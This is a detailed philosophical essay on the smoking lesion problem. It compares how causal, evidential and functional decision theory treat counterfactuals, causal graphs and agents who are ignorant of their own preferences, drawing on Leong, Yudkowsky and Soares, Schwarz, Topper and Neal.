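Leong's 2019 post, *Counterfactuals*, concerns a simplified smoking lesion in which everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and people without it do neither. The lesion lies outside the "core" part of the brain and affects the core by sending hormones. Leong asks why people who imagine a non-smoker smoking don't also imagine her having the lesion.

One possible explanation is that the lesion is an extra step away, since it acts on the brain, which makes the decision. Leong thinks it more useful to look at the individual links. The link between a person's brain and her decision is so tight that a mismatch is hard to imagine. A chip could receive the brain's output and make the final decision, but adding the chip would hardly leave the problem the same. The link between the lesion and the brain is looser, because one can imagine that the hormones never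 arrive. Leong says this contradicts the story but isn't physically inconsistent.

Leong compares his account with causal decision theory, which also changes something at one point in time and lets the effects follow. When someone with the lesion considers refraining from smoking, causal decision theory changes her act but leaves her brain as it was, so she imagines a brain that has settled on smoking and a body that refrains. Leong makes the change earlier, before the hormones reach her brain, so her brain and her act still agree. Neither change affects whether she gets cancer.

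But blocking the hormones only explains how a smoker could have refrained, whereas Leong's example imagines a non-smoker smoking. In his simplified version, a non-smoker has no lesion and so no hormones to block. To imagine her smoking, one has to supply the hormones from somewhere else or change her brain directly, which looks more like adding a chip than removing an influence. The difficulty is smaller in Version B, where 10% of people without the lesion smoke anyway.

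Leong still has to explain why a scenario that contradicts the story counts as the same problem. He appeals to the purpose of each element. A brain's purpose is to make decisions and a predictor's is to predict them, so a problem feels broken if either stops doing its job. The lesion has two purposes, to affect behaviour and to cause cancer. If it stops affecting behaviour, it still causes cancer, so the problem doesn't feel broken.

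This test is too permissive. It would also allow one to remove the lesion's effect on cancer and keep its effect on smoking, since the lesion would still have a purpose, but hardly anyone would accept a story about a harmless lesion as the same problem. The effect on smoking is also essential to the problem, because without it there would be no evidential argument for refraining. Leong may be right about when people *feel* that a problem is intact, but that feeling could be mistaken.

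### Convention and the same problem

Leong accepts that part of the answer is conventional. He thinks the physical situation determines how much must change to break a link without inconsistency. Social and linguistic conventions then determine whether people accept the result as the same problem. He mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's idea that "better" in a judgement about art breaks down into hundreds of more objective questions that people weight differently. Whether a counterfactual is valid might similarly depend on dozens of factors.

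Leong examined the role of convention in an earlier post, *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*. He observes that some statements in a decision problem seem to cover every scenario the agent might imagine, while others may cover only the actual one. "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would be right whatever the agent chose. If the agent instead learns from an infallible source that Omega *will* predict her choice correctly, that may be true only of the choice she actually makes. Similarly, saying that a box "always contains" $1,000 seems to cover every scenario, while saying that it "contains" $1,000 may cover only the actual one. Leong adds that a statement about the rules of a game usually applies to every scenario, since people normally try to win within the rules and don't expect their decisions to change them.

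His examples come from Newcomb's problem, but the smoking lesion contains the same ambiguity. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent cannot control whether she has the lesion. This is most naturally read as applying to all her options, so it is odd to imagine the lesion's presence depending on her choice. The lesion also causes people to love smoking. A reader can take this as a fact about the population and about the source of the agent's inclination, without assuming that the lesion determines her act in every scenario she imagines. If so, a scenario in which she has the lesion and refrains is consistent with the problem. An evidential decision theorist can still agree that the agent has no control over the lesion, because the theorist claims only that smoking would be a *sign* of it.

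Leong saw the obvious worry that what counts as a good decision surely isn't just a matter of convention. He left his answer for another post but hinted that probabilities, too, are somewhere between subjective and objective. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled answers the worry differently in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a reply to another of Leong's posts. Tailcalled holds that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. If a process such as evolution selects agents in a causal universe for their ability to bring about certain consequences, the best agents will reason causally. That would explain why holding the lesion fixed is more than a habit of speech, but not why anyone should one-box in Newcomb's problem. Leong and shminux both think one should, so they would need a further explanation.

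In the comments on Leong's post, shminux objected to the entire approach. He argued that counterfactuals are in the mind, so they depend on mental models and conventions. He also argued that there is only one world, and that talk of what could have been tempts people to argue with reality. He thought the paired statements in Leong's examples were identical, though some sounded more confused than others. Leong largely shared the intuition that there is one world, but still thought people could construct a meaningful, though not unique, notion of counterfactuals as part of their map of it.

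The two positions are closer than they sound, since both treat counterfactuals as something in the mind. shminux still faces Leong's question even though he insists on a single world, because at most one of the worlds he compares is actual.

### What the agent still believes

Changing the problem, believing that the lesion-to-choice link is absent, and cutting an arrow inside a hypothetical differ in what the agent should expect to see. Suppose someone changes the problem so that the lesion has no influence on smoking, and half the population still smokes. Then 2,500 of the 5,000 smokers have the lesion, compared with 4,500 in the original population, and the cancer rate is 50% among smokers and non-smokers alike. An agent who wrongly believed that the link was absent would expect these figures in the original population too, and would charge smokers far too little if she sold life insurance.

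The causal decision theorist would not make this mistake. She expects 89.2% of smokers to get cancer, and once she has smoked she should expect the same of herself, unless she has other evidence about whether she has the lesion. Before the choice she values smoking at $501,000. Afterwards her expected utility drops to $109,000. This is bad news, but it gives her no reason to regret her decision. If asked how she would have fared by refraining, she keeps her new beliefs about the lesion, subtracts the $1,000 that smoking gave her, and answers $108,000.

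Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. They write that hypotheticals are "not themselves beliefs" but instruments that the agent constructs from her beliefs. When Carl, the causal decision theorist in their examples, changes a variable, he changes a representation in his head, not the thing it represents. Cutting the arrow from lesion to choice therefore doesn't commit him to a false belief about the lesion.

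Yudkowsky and Soares use another example to argue that a tool can still be a bad one. Death can predict perfectly whether Carl will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. Someone offers Carl a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin choose his city, he has a 50% chance of escaping, and he values survival at $1,000,000. But in Carl's hypotheticals, Death's location stays the same while his own changes, so picking a city himself looks at least as good as tossing the coin. He declines the coin, even though he believes that he will certainly die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares take this mismatch as evidence against causal decision theory. So it isn't enough to defend the cut in the smoking lesion by saying that it is only hypothetical. The defense also needs some reason to think that the lesion, unlike Death, may stay fixed when the agent imagines acting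 differently.

Leong's "reinterpreting the problem" is mostly a hypothetical cut of this kind. On his account, the hormones reach the brain of anyone who actually has the lesion, and he imagines them missing only to work out what would happen if she refrained. This contradicts the problem statement only if the statement covers imagined scenarios as well as the actual one, and the argument of his post on social convention implies that whether it does is open to interpretation. He changes the problem when he makes the correlation perfect and introduces the hormones, but the cut itself requires neither change.

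Distinguishing beliefs from hypotheticals cannot answer his complaint that the lesion makes no difference among agents who all follow functional decision theory, because that complaint concerns what the agents *actually* do.

### Does smoking dominate refraining?

A defender of smoking cannot avoid the question of what to hold fixed by appealing to dominance. Comparing acts state by state works only if the states are independent of the acts, as Schwarz explains in his lecture notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The student who saw no point in studying for his exam overlooked this condition when he made the same appeal.

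Everyone can agree about the student, because studying influences whether he passes. The smoking lesion is harder because "independent" has two meanings. The states are causally independent of the acts, since smoking has no causal influence on cancer, but they are not probabilistically independent, since cancer is more probable given smoking. The two theories disagree about whether causal independence is enough to make the state-by-state argument sound.

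Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every method for constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. For a causal decision theorist, one act dominates another if switching to it, while holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, is sometimes better and never worse. A functional decision theorist instead switches the output of the decision function and holds the relevant subjunctive dependencies constant. They also define an evidential version, in which one act dominates another if its conditional expected utility is higher. By that definition, refraining "dominates" smoking in the example population, by $892,000 to $109,000.

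That evidential definition stretches the word "dominance", which normally means doing at least as well in *every* state, because comparing two averages doesn't involve states at all. Their main point still holds without the definition. One has to decide what stays fixed before comparing the options state by state, so the claim that smoking dominates follows from the causal method and can't be an independent argument for it.

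A causal decision theorist can still object that evidential decision theory would recommend smoking if the agent in Version B learned that she had the lesion, and also if she learned that she didn't. She therefore refrains only because she doesn't know whether she has it, even though she knows that either answer would lead her to smoke. One doesn't have to accept causal decision theory to find this awkward. An evidential decision theorist can reply that the agent *is* ignorant, and has to choose on the evidence she has.

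Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve. In the smoking lesion, this test isn't neutral either. The smokers in the example population average $109,000 and the non-smokers $892,000, so refraining does better on a direct comparison. Smoking does better only if an evaluator compares smokers and refrainers who have the lesion equally often, for instance by randomly assigning people to one policy or the other. Half of each group would then have the lesion, and smokers would average $501,000 and refrainers $500,000. But random assignment itself breaks the link from lesion to choice for the people in the test.

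## How does functional decision theory calculate its answer?

Functional decision theory also recommends smoking, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this twice. Their short informal argument leaves out how the lesion affects the choice. In their formal model, later in the paper, the lesion determines who smokes.

### The informal argument

The informal argument's premise is that a tumour, unlike Newcomb's predictor, doesn't model anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the cancer is not evaluating the agent's future decisions". The agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as a causal decision theorist, which are $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining if half the population has the lesion.

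The informal argument gives her a reason to think that her decision makes no difference to the lesion or the cancer. It doesn't address Leong's complaint, which is about whether the lesion makes any difference to her decision.

### Two utility functions and two decision functions

In the formal model, the agent has probabilities for a set of variables and a graph of how they depend on one another. One of the variables stands for the output of the calculation she is performing, which sounds circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can have a variable for a value she hasn't worked out yet, and that a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

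The lesion makes people love smoking, so Fiona, the FDT agent, may have either of two utility functions, S or R. S values smoking at $1,000, while R values it at minus $1 and is otherwise identical. As in Version A, people with the lesion have S and people without it have R.

A utility function is part of what FDT takes as input, so the same theory may return different acts for S and R, much as a calculator returns different numbers for different sums. Let FDT(S) be the act it returns for an agent with S, and FDT(R) the act it returns for an agent with R. (The paper's own notation lists the inputs in full.) The lesion then determines which of these outputs controls what Fiona does:

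> ACT = FDT(S), if she has the lesion
>
> ACT = FDT(R), if she does not

Three arrows therefore run into her act, one from the lesion and one from the output of each of the two functions. The lesion changes only which function her brain is running, not what either function returns.

### Fiona's two hypotheticals

Suppose Fiona has the lesion but doesn't know it. Let p be the probability she assigns to having it, and q the probability she assigns to FDT(R) being "smoke". She needs q because, for all she knows, FDT(R) is the output that determines her choice.

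Since her utility function is in fact S, her calculation intervenes on FDT(S). She sets it first to "smoke" and then to "refrain", and neither setting affects the lesion:

> P(lesion | do(FDT(S) = smoke)) = P(lesion | do(FDT(S) = refrain)) = p

As before, her chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000 if she has the lesion and $990,000 if she doesn't. Her two hypotheticals then have these expected utilities:

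> Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
>
> Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The second half of each line is the same, because a Fiona without the lesion does whatever FDT(R) returns, and changing FDT(S) doesn't affect that. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000.

She can't yet be sure that q is 0, but Yudkowsky and Soares leave the reader to verify that it is. A Fiona without the lesion has R and intervenes on FDT(R). In her calculation, switching the output from "refrain" to "smoke" costs her $1 if she lacks the lesion and makes no difference otherwise. That makes smoking worse by (1 − p) × $1, so she refrains.

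With p = 0.5 and q = 0, the figures for the Fiona who has the lesion are as follows:

| | If she has the lesion | If she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT(S) = smoke | Smokes, $11,000 | Refrains, $990,000 | $500,500 |
| FDT(S) = refrain | Refrains, $10,000 | Refrains, $990,000 | $500,000 |

The gap is $500, half of what the informal argument gave. In the informal version, she imagines smoking and enjoying it whether or not she has the lesion. In the formal version, she imagines that FDT(S) makes a difference only if it controls her body, and there is a 50% chance that it doesn't. Both versions reach the same verdict, but only the formal one includes the lesion's influence on smoking.

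### Does the intervention cut an arrow?

Carl, the causal decision theorist, cuts the arrow from the lesion to his act when he sets his act. Fiona sets FDT(S) instead. Yudkowsky and Soares give the lesion, FDT(S) and FDT(R) starting probabilities that don't depend on anything else in the model. No arrow runs into FDT(S), so setting it cuts no arrow. The arrow from the lesion to her act remains in both hypotheticals.

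This fits what the variable stands for, which is the output of a function on a given input. That output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, so a damaged artery can't change it.

It also means that the do-operator has very little effect here. If nothing influences a variable, learning its value and setting its value have the same effect on everything else. Someone who *learned* that FDT(S) was "smoke" would still have a probability p of having the lesion. If she learned that she was about to smoke, however, she could infer that she almost certainly had it. Fiona avoids the evidential argument for refraining because she asks about the output of a function and treats her own act as a consequence of that output.

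The lesion's influence is also visible in what such agents actually do. Take 10,000 Fionas, half of them with the lesion. The 5,000 with the lesion smoke and 4,950 of them get cancer. The other 5,000 refrain and 50 of them get cancer. The lesion raises the rate of smoking from 0% to 100%, a stronger effect than in the Version B example, where it raises the rate from 10% to 90%. Leong assumed that agents who follow FDT would all choose alike, and these don't. (Whether one may split a single theory into two procedures like this is open to dispute.)

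The smokers in this population average $11,000 and the others $990,000, so the average over everyone is $500,500, which is the value of Fiona's "smoke" hypothetical. If everyone with the lesion refrained instead, the same people would get cancer and the average would be $500,000, the value of her "refrain" hypothetical. Her figures describe whole populations in which agents with the lesion follow one policy or the other. Comparing these populations is fair without assigning people to smoke at random, which an evaluator had to do when comparing smokers with refrainers directly.

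In the "refrain" hypothetical, the lesion has no effect on anyone's smoking, because FDT(S) and FDT(R) are both "refrain" and it makes no difference which of them the lesion selects. One might raise this as an objection, but it follows from what the two functions return in that scenario. Fiona doesn't delete the lesion's influence to construct the scenario, which also isn't the one she actually lives in.

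### A model with one decision function

FDT can also treat the lesion differently. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, works through a version with a gene in place of the lesion and only one decision function. In his example, 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the gene, and 80% of people with the gene and 20% of people without it get cancer. Cancer lowers the agent's utility by 100, and smoking raises it by 5.

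An evidential decision theorist expects a 65% chance of cancer if she smokes and 26% if she doesn't, so she compares −60 with −26 and refrains. To get FDT's answer, Topper draws one arrow into smoking from the gene and another from the decision function. For each option, he sets the function's output to that option and removes every other arrow into smoking. In his words, "we treat the decision function as the sole cause of the action". The agent's chance of cancer is then the same for both options. If half the population had the gene, it would be 50%, and she would compare −45 with −50 and smoke.

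Both of these hypotheticals omit the link from gene to choice. Intervening on the decision function wouldn't remove that link by itself, because an intervention cuts only the arrows into the variable it sets, and the gene's arrow goes into smoking. Topper deletes that arrow as an extra step, because a decision to smoke wouldn't settle whether she smoked if the gene could still affect her smoking directly. The two-function model avoids this problem by giving each function complete control over the act when the lesion selects that function.

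Topper admits that his agent's act may look as disconnected from her circumstances as it does in causal decision theory. He replies that her act depends on her decision function, which takes the whole state of the problem as its input. But she doesn't know whether she has the gene, so the input can include only its probability, which is the same for everyone. Two agents who differ only in their genes therefore have the same input and act the same way. If everyone in his population followed FDT and gained 5 from smoking, they would all smoke, and the figures of 75% and 10% would be false of them. Leong's complaint therefore applies fully to Topper's model.

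### Preferences that the agent cannot identify

The two-function model keeps the link from lesion to choice, but it oddly requires Fiona to score outcomes with S without knowing that it is S and not R. If she knew, her p would be 1 and she would face the easy decision that shminux ended up with.

Demski's forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes how an agent could be like this. One part of the agent holds her beliefs and has no information about her utility function. A second part uses those beliefs and the utility function to calculate the value of each act. The first part can't observe the second part's calculations. Demski concedes that this is "simply a bad agent design", but thinks it may be a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

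Fiona must also be ignorant of the result of her own calculation. With p at 0.5, it favours smoking by $500 if she has S and refraining by 50 cents if she has R, so she could tell from the result which one she has. She can find out only by noticing what she does. Once she sees herself smoking, she can infer that she has the lesion, her chance of cancer rises from 50% to 99%, and her expected utility falls from $500,500 to $11,000.

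A commenter on Demski's post thought that agents of this kind reason inconsistently, because they give some probability to having the other set of preferences but score that case with the preferences they actually have. Fiona does this too when she includes the term q × $1,000, which values smoking at $1,000 for a person without the lesion, although that person would slightly dislike it. The term is the same in both hypotheticals, so it doesn't affect her choice.

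Repairing the model in the obvious way, by scoring each case with the preferences Fiona would have in it, would break the link from lesion to choice. The commenter suggests that this is how one would ordinarily score the cases. But the inputs to FDT(S) and FDT(R) differ only in how they score outcomes. If Fiona scored the lesion case with S and the other case with R, whichever preferences she really had, the two inputs would be identical, leaving one function with one output. At p = 0.5, smoking would be better by 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499.50. Everyone would smoke, including the people who dislike it, so the lesion would no longer influence anyone's choice. The two-function model keeps the link only because Fiona's choice reflects preferences that she can't identify.

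### Where the two models disagree

The same commenter devised a case against causal decision theory in which it matters whether a model has one decision function or two. Demski's post describes two types of robot, built in equal numbers, that can't tell which type they are. One type loves smoking and the other doesn't, and a hunter destroys every smoke-lover whether or not it smokes. In the commenter's version, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if the hunter then destroys it. If it survived, it would become terribly ill and lose 90 overall. A robot of the other type loses 100 by smoking, whether or not it is destroyed. Refraining is worth 0 to both types, and none of the robots cares about being destroyed.

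Smoke-lovers should apparently smoke, since the hunter always destroys them. But a smoke-lover who follows causal decision theory thinks it is equally likely to be the other type and survive. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it refrains. Topper's method also gives −40, because his single decision function controls the act for both types of robot.

In a two-function model, the smoke-lover sets only the output that controls smoke-lovers. If it is the other type, the other function controls it, and that function returns "refrain". Smoking is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is more than 0. Keeping the arrow from type to act therefore changes the verdict here, though it did not in the smoking lesion. Topper's general rule is that FDT agrees with causal decision theory whenever the agent's act is the only variable that depends on her decision function. The robots are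 a counterexample, because the function the smoke-lover is running controls its act in only some of the cases it considers possible.

Another commenter defended the causal answer by retelling the case with a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones, in a kingdom where nobody can be sure which they are. Someone with no idea whether she is good would be wise to leave the sword alone. If she felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it, she could infer that she was good and pick it up, but she would then be using information she isn't supposed to have in this problem.

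Something similar happens in the two-function calculation. The smoke-lover sets the output for smoke-lovers, and not the other one, because it *is* a smoke-lover, even though it doesn't believe that it is. This leads to better results, since every smoke-lover gains 10 and no other robot loses anything. But it also means that the agent's ignorance of its own preferences hardly affects how well it chooses.

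### Who draws the graph?

All of these calculations start from a finished graph. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a rule without one. They first write FDT with a "true" operator, which would take any logical sentence and update the agent's probabilities to a scenario where that sentence holds. For instance, it could give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if another conjecture about prime numbers were false. But nobody knows how to define this operator, so they require the graph as an input, with arrows that already specify what changes when a function's output changes, and apply Pearl's do-operator to it.

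Fiona has to suppose something impossible. If FDT(S) is in fact "smoke", then "FDT(S) is 'refrain'" is false in the way that a wrong sum is false. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that draws on his referee report on the paper, objects that there are no good models of how to suppose such a thing. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime number, but they do it to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if Fiona reasoned like that, she could conclude both that refraining would give her cancer and that it wouldn't.

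The agent avoids such conclusions by using the graph, because she never derives anything from the impossible supposition. She changes FDT(S), follows the arrows to her act and its payoff, and holds everything else fixed. This is simple in the smoking lesion, where only her act depends directly on FDT(S). Schwarz's objection does little to undermine the calculation, but it leaves open why the arrows are drawn as they are.

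Pearl's methods give a partial answer for causal arrows. If researchers randomly assigned people to smoke and found no effect on cancer, they would have good evidence that no causal arrow runs from smoking to cancer. No comparable experiment exists for the output of a decision function. Making Fiona smoke sets her act but doesn't change FDT(S). Paying her to refrain changes the function's input, so it shows what FDT returns in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method for inferring these dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and Topper says much the same.

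Fiona also couldn't decide from statistics alone whether to draw an arrow from FDT(S) to cancer. In the population of Fionas, 99% of smokers get cancer and 1% of the others do. The same percentages would fit a case in which cancer did depend on her decision function, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. Her only ground for leaving out the arrow is the informal argument. The formal model doesn't replace that argument, because the equation that keeps the probability of the lesion at p is correct only if leaving out the arrow is correct.

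A second missing arrow is harder to justify. When Fiona supposes that FDT(S) is "refrain", she leaves FDT(R) as it was, although both are outputs of the same theory on almost identical inputs. Schwarz asks, about cases of this kind, whether an agent who supposes that FDT returned a different act in one problem may hold fixed what it returns in another. In the smoking lesion Fiona would smoke either way, though her gap in favour of smoking would grow from $500 to $1,000 if she imagined FDT(R) changing along with FDT(S). With the robots the answer affects the choice, because a smoke-lover who imagined both outputs changing together would be back at −40 and would refrain. Neither the story of the lesion nor FDT's formula determines how far the two outputs should change together. Yudkowsky and Soares drew them as separate, and without that separation Fiona would have to imagine people with and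 without the lesion all choosing alike.

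## If everyone who follows the theory chooses alike, how can the lesion affect the choice?

Leong thinks that the smoking lesion problem is "not that well defined" when the person choosing follows functional decision theory. Written out in steps, his argument is:

1. A function returns the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. Agents who follow FDT in the smoking lesion problem run the same function on the same input.
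3. They therefore all choose alike, whether or not they have the lesion.
4. In the story, people with the lesion are more likely to smoke.
5. The story is therefore false of agents who follow FDT.

Followers of other theories face the same difficulty. Causal decision theorists with the same beliefs and tastes would all smoke, with or without the lesion, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a population of EDT agents would all refrain. But an FDT agent would find the difficulty harder to ignore, because she has to consider who else is running her decision function.

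Leong calls the agents who must choose alike a "reference class". In statistics, the term means the group whose frequencies one applies to an individual, as when an insurer prices a 20-year-old nurse either as a young driver or as a nurse. Yudkowsky and Soares don't use the term, and their nearest equivalent is the set of things that subjunctively depend on the same function. Levinstein and Soares specify what has to match, describing an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities". The set of things that depend on the same function is wider than Leong's class because it includes things that don't choose, such as a predictor's model of the agent, but also narrower because the choices of two people who both follow FDT but want different things need not vary together.

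It is less clear how similar the inputs must be. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who would like to be fit but hates going to the gym. If she follows FDT, she goes this week because she expects to decide the same way next week, provided there are "no relevant differences" between the two decisions. Her beliefs will have changed a little by then, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't be requiring identical inputs. Schwarz gives an example of what can happen if the class is large. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist, so FDT recommends that he have children. A defender of FDT could reply that the father's beliefs and tastes were probably different, but would then need to explain which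 differences count.

In the smoking lesion problem, a liking for cigarettes is surely a relevant difference. The story also doesn't require that the people in the statistics follow FDT, or that their bodies always do what they decide. Leong's conclusion depends on assumptions about all three, and the lesion could influence smoking if any of these assumptions is false.

### A lesion that changes what people want

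If the lesion changes people's preferences, agents with and without it give FDT different inputs and may get different answers. The two-function model works this way, but its agent can't tell which preferences she has.

A small change to the story avoids that problem. Suppose the lesion only makes people more likely to enjoy smoking, so that 90% of people with the lesion enjoy it and 10% of people without it do. Everyone knows her own tastes and follows FDT, and only those who enjoy smoking smoke. If 5,000 people have the lesion and 5,000 don't, then 4,500 people with the lesion smoke and 500 without it do. These figures match the Version B example, although everyone here follows FDT.

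An agent who likes smoking should assign a 90% probability to having the lesion. Smoking is then worth 0.9 × $11,000 + 0.1 × $991,000 = $109,000, which is $1,000 more than refraining, so she smokes.

Leong could respond by narrowing the reference class to FDT agents who like smoking. These agents all choose alike, whether or not they have the lesion. But their choosing alike no longer contradicts the story, because the lesion affects who smokes by affecting who is in the class, and nine out of ten members have it.

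This version keeps the lesion's influence and most of the agent's ignorance about whether she has it. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate only that she can't *directly* observe the lesion, which is still true here. But her taste for smoking is already evidence of the lesion before she chooses, so smoking gives her no further evidence. This version also differs from Version B, in which everyone enjoys smoking.

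### A lesion that overrides the decision

In Version B the lesion can't work through tastes, but it could interfere after the agent has decided. She resolves not to smoke, and a craving makes her light a cigarette anyway. Suppose this happens to 40% of the people with the lesion who decide to refrain, and to nobody else. Everyone who decides to smoke does so. With a 50% chance of having the lesion, the agent's two possible decisions are worth:

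| | If she has the lesion | If she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to smoke | $11,000 | $991,000 | $501,000 |
| Decide to refrain | $10,400 | $990,000 | $500,200 |

The extra $400 in the bottom row is the $1,000 pleasure of smoking multiplied by the 40% chance that she smokes despite her decision. Deciding to smoke is better by $800, so FDT recommends it.

This calculation keeps the lesion's arrow into smoking. Topper deleted the corresponding arrow, but FDT doesn't require a decision to determine the act. The agent can set the output of her decision function, let the lesion interfere at its usual rate, and average over the results.

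In this version, her act is evidence about the lesion but her decision is not. People with and without the lesion reason identically and reach the same decision, so after deciding to refrain she still has a 50% chance of having it. If she then finds herself smoking, she can be certain that she has it, and her chance of cancer rises to 99%. If she manages to refrain, her chance of having the lesion falls to 37.5%, since 3,000 of the 8,000 people who would succeed in refraining have it, and her chance of cancer falls to about 38%.

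This evidence gives her no reason to decide to refrain, because her chance of cancer is still 50% when averaged over the two ways her decision could turn out.

If everyone in this population takes FDT's advice, all 10,000 decide to smoke and do so, as Leong would predict. The lesion could make a difference only by overriding a decision to refrain, and here nobody makes that decision.

Among people who decide to smoke, smoking can correlate with the lesion only if some of those without the lesion fail to carry out their decision. Perhaps they feel sick at the first puff and stop before enjoying it. If this happens to 40% of them, the lesion raises the smoking rate from 60% to 100%. Deciding to smoke is still better, since it is worth $500,800, against $500,200 for deciding not to. To reproduce the 90% and 10% of the Version B example, though, nine out of ten people without the lesion would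 have to fail. The more strongly the lesion influences smoking in this way, the less the decision matters. In Leong's simplified version, where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the agent would have nothing to decide if the lesion worked this way.

A commenter under Leong's post rejected the idea of an FDT agent with an urge. He wrote that a procedure which "has a disposition to smoke" must be some theory other than FDT, one that can cope with uncertainty about its own dispositions. He considered "urge" and "disposition" informal descriptions of something a decision theory should take into account, and thought it a kind of category mistake to ask what a precisely defined theory would do "if it had the smoking lesion". He thought the problem interests people because they sometimes worry that they are running on "corrupted hardware". Leong agreed that he hadn't fully dealt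 with this and said he was, for now, only trying to work out counterfactuals for uncorrupted agents.

The comment is right about the procedure but not necessarily about the person. If a craving overrides the agent's decision, the procedure that reached the decision can still be FDT, just as a calculator with a faulty display can still be computing the right sum. If the lesion instead altered the reasoning itself, for instance by adding a bonus to the score for smoking that corresponded to nothing the agent wanted, her brain would be computing some other function, and the lesion would have changed her decision theory.

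### A lesion that changes the decision rule

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), calls "absurd" the idea that a lesion could influence smoking by making people follow a different decision theory. A realistic lesion, he argues, would also make people smoke more if they had never heard of the lesion or of any link between smoking and cancer. Someone who likes smoking and knows of no reason against it will smoke whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory, so switching theories wouldn't change how much she smokes. A lesion that makes her smoke more must therefore work in some other way, such as through her desires.

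Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts this for Ahmed's version of the problem but describes another in which everyone knows the facts. In his story, everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted even more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others didn't. Researchers later found a real correlation, and a trial that randomly forced people to smoke or not showed that smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. Neal concludes that the only remaining explanation is a common cause of both cancer and people's decision rules. He admits that this is implausible, though not much more so than the usual story.

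Neal also discusses an argument by Ellery Eells, who wrote in 1982 that a common cause can affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not her choice of decision rule. This is close to Leong's argument, with "rational" in place of "follows FDT". If everyone is rational and has the same beliefs and desires, they all make the same choice and the common cause makes no difference. Neal replies that Eells's argument requires people who have all found the correct decision theory, not just people who are trying to be rational. But the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades.

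Neal's story gives the lesion a way to influence smoking among people with the same tastes, which Version B lacked. Suppose that 90% of the people with the lesion follow FDT and the rest follow EDT, while among people without the lesion the proportions are reversed. If the EDT followers refrain, as on the usual reading of their theory, there are again 4,500 smokers with the lesion and 500 without it. All the FDT agents choose alike, as Leong said they would, but most of them have the lesion. His argument shows only that the lesion can't influence smoking among people who already follow FDT, and the lesion can still influence who follows FDT.

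An agent who knows that she follows FDT should then give herself a 90% chance of having the lesion. Her calculation is the same as that of the agent who knows that she likes smoking. Smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so she smokes. As before, she gets the bad news before she acts, this time by noticing how she reasons.

She might not know which theory she follows. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain that she follows FDT, and that she holds this fixed in every hypothetical. Without that certainty, her probability of having the lesion returns to 50%, and the probability that FDT's output controls what she does is also only 50%. Smoking is then better by 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, and seeing herself smoke gives her new information. This version keeps everything in the story, including her ignorance, but it is strange in much the same way as the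 two-function model, because she has to reason by a method without recognising that she is using it.

A complication specific to FDT is that the lesion might promote either FDT itself or whichever theory recommends smoking. In the second case, if FDT recommended refraining, the lesion would lead people to some other theory, and many of those with the lesion would smoke anyway. FDT's output would then affect fewer people's behaviour, but it still wouldn't affect who has the lesion. Any difference the output made would favour smoking, because the only effect of recommending it would be that more people enjoyed cigarettes at no risk to themselves.

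Neal also thinks that one should smoke when the lesion affects decision rules, although he argues from CDT. He imagines someone who notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than people she considers irrational, perhaps because a gene affects both thinking and cancer. He asks whether she would expect to protect herself by doing something she thought irrational, and wonders whether that is even coherent. He admits that he is relying on intuition and that a defender of EDT might disagree.

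He also finds that one of the usual arguments for smoking becomes weaker. A smoker can normally tell a non-smoker that she could have done better, since she gave up a pleasure for nothing. But if her whole way of making decisions led her to refrain, it is less clear that she could have done better, except through an unusual effort.

### Statistics about other people

Perhaps the figures don't describe anyone who follows FDT. Researchers collected them from ordinary people, who smoke or refrain out of habit, because of their friends, or after reasoning badly. The agent in the problem follows FDT and is an exception, so everything in the story about smoking and the lesion would be true, but only of other people.

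Figures about a population are often still a good guide to an unusual member of it, though a weaker one than they are to a typical member. Neal calculates how good a guide they are in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor relies on statistics about categories of people. In one of his examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall. A participant knows that she belongs to a minority, a fifth of all participants, which the predictor doesn't take into account. If she has no idea how people in this minority tend to choose, she should think the prediction about her has about a 56% chance of being right.

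An FDT agent can go further, because she can work out how other FDT agents choose. If they all have the same tastes and information, they all smoke, with or without the lesion, so her own smoking is no evidence about whether she has it. Assuming that the lesion doesn't also influence who follows FDT, her chance of having it is 50% whatever she does, and the expected value of smoking is $501,000, compared with $500,000 for not smoking. An insurer who knew only that she smoked would put her chance of cancer at 89.2%. If he also knew that she followed FDT, he should put it at 50%.

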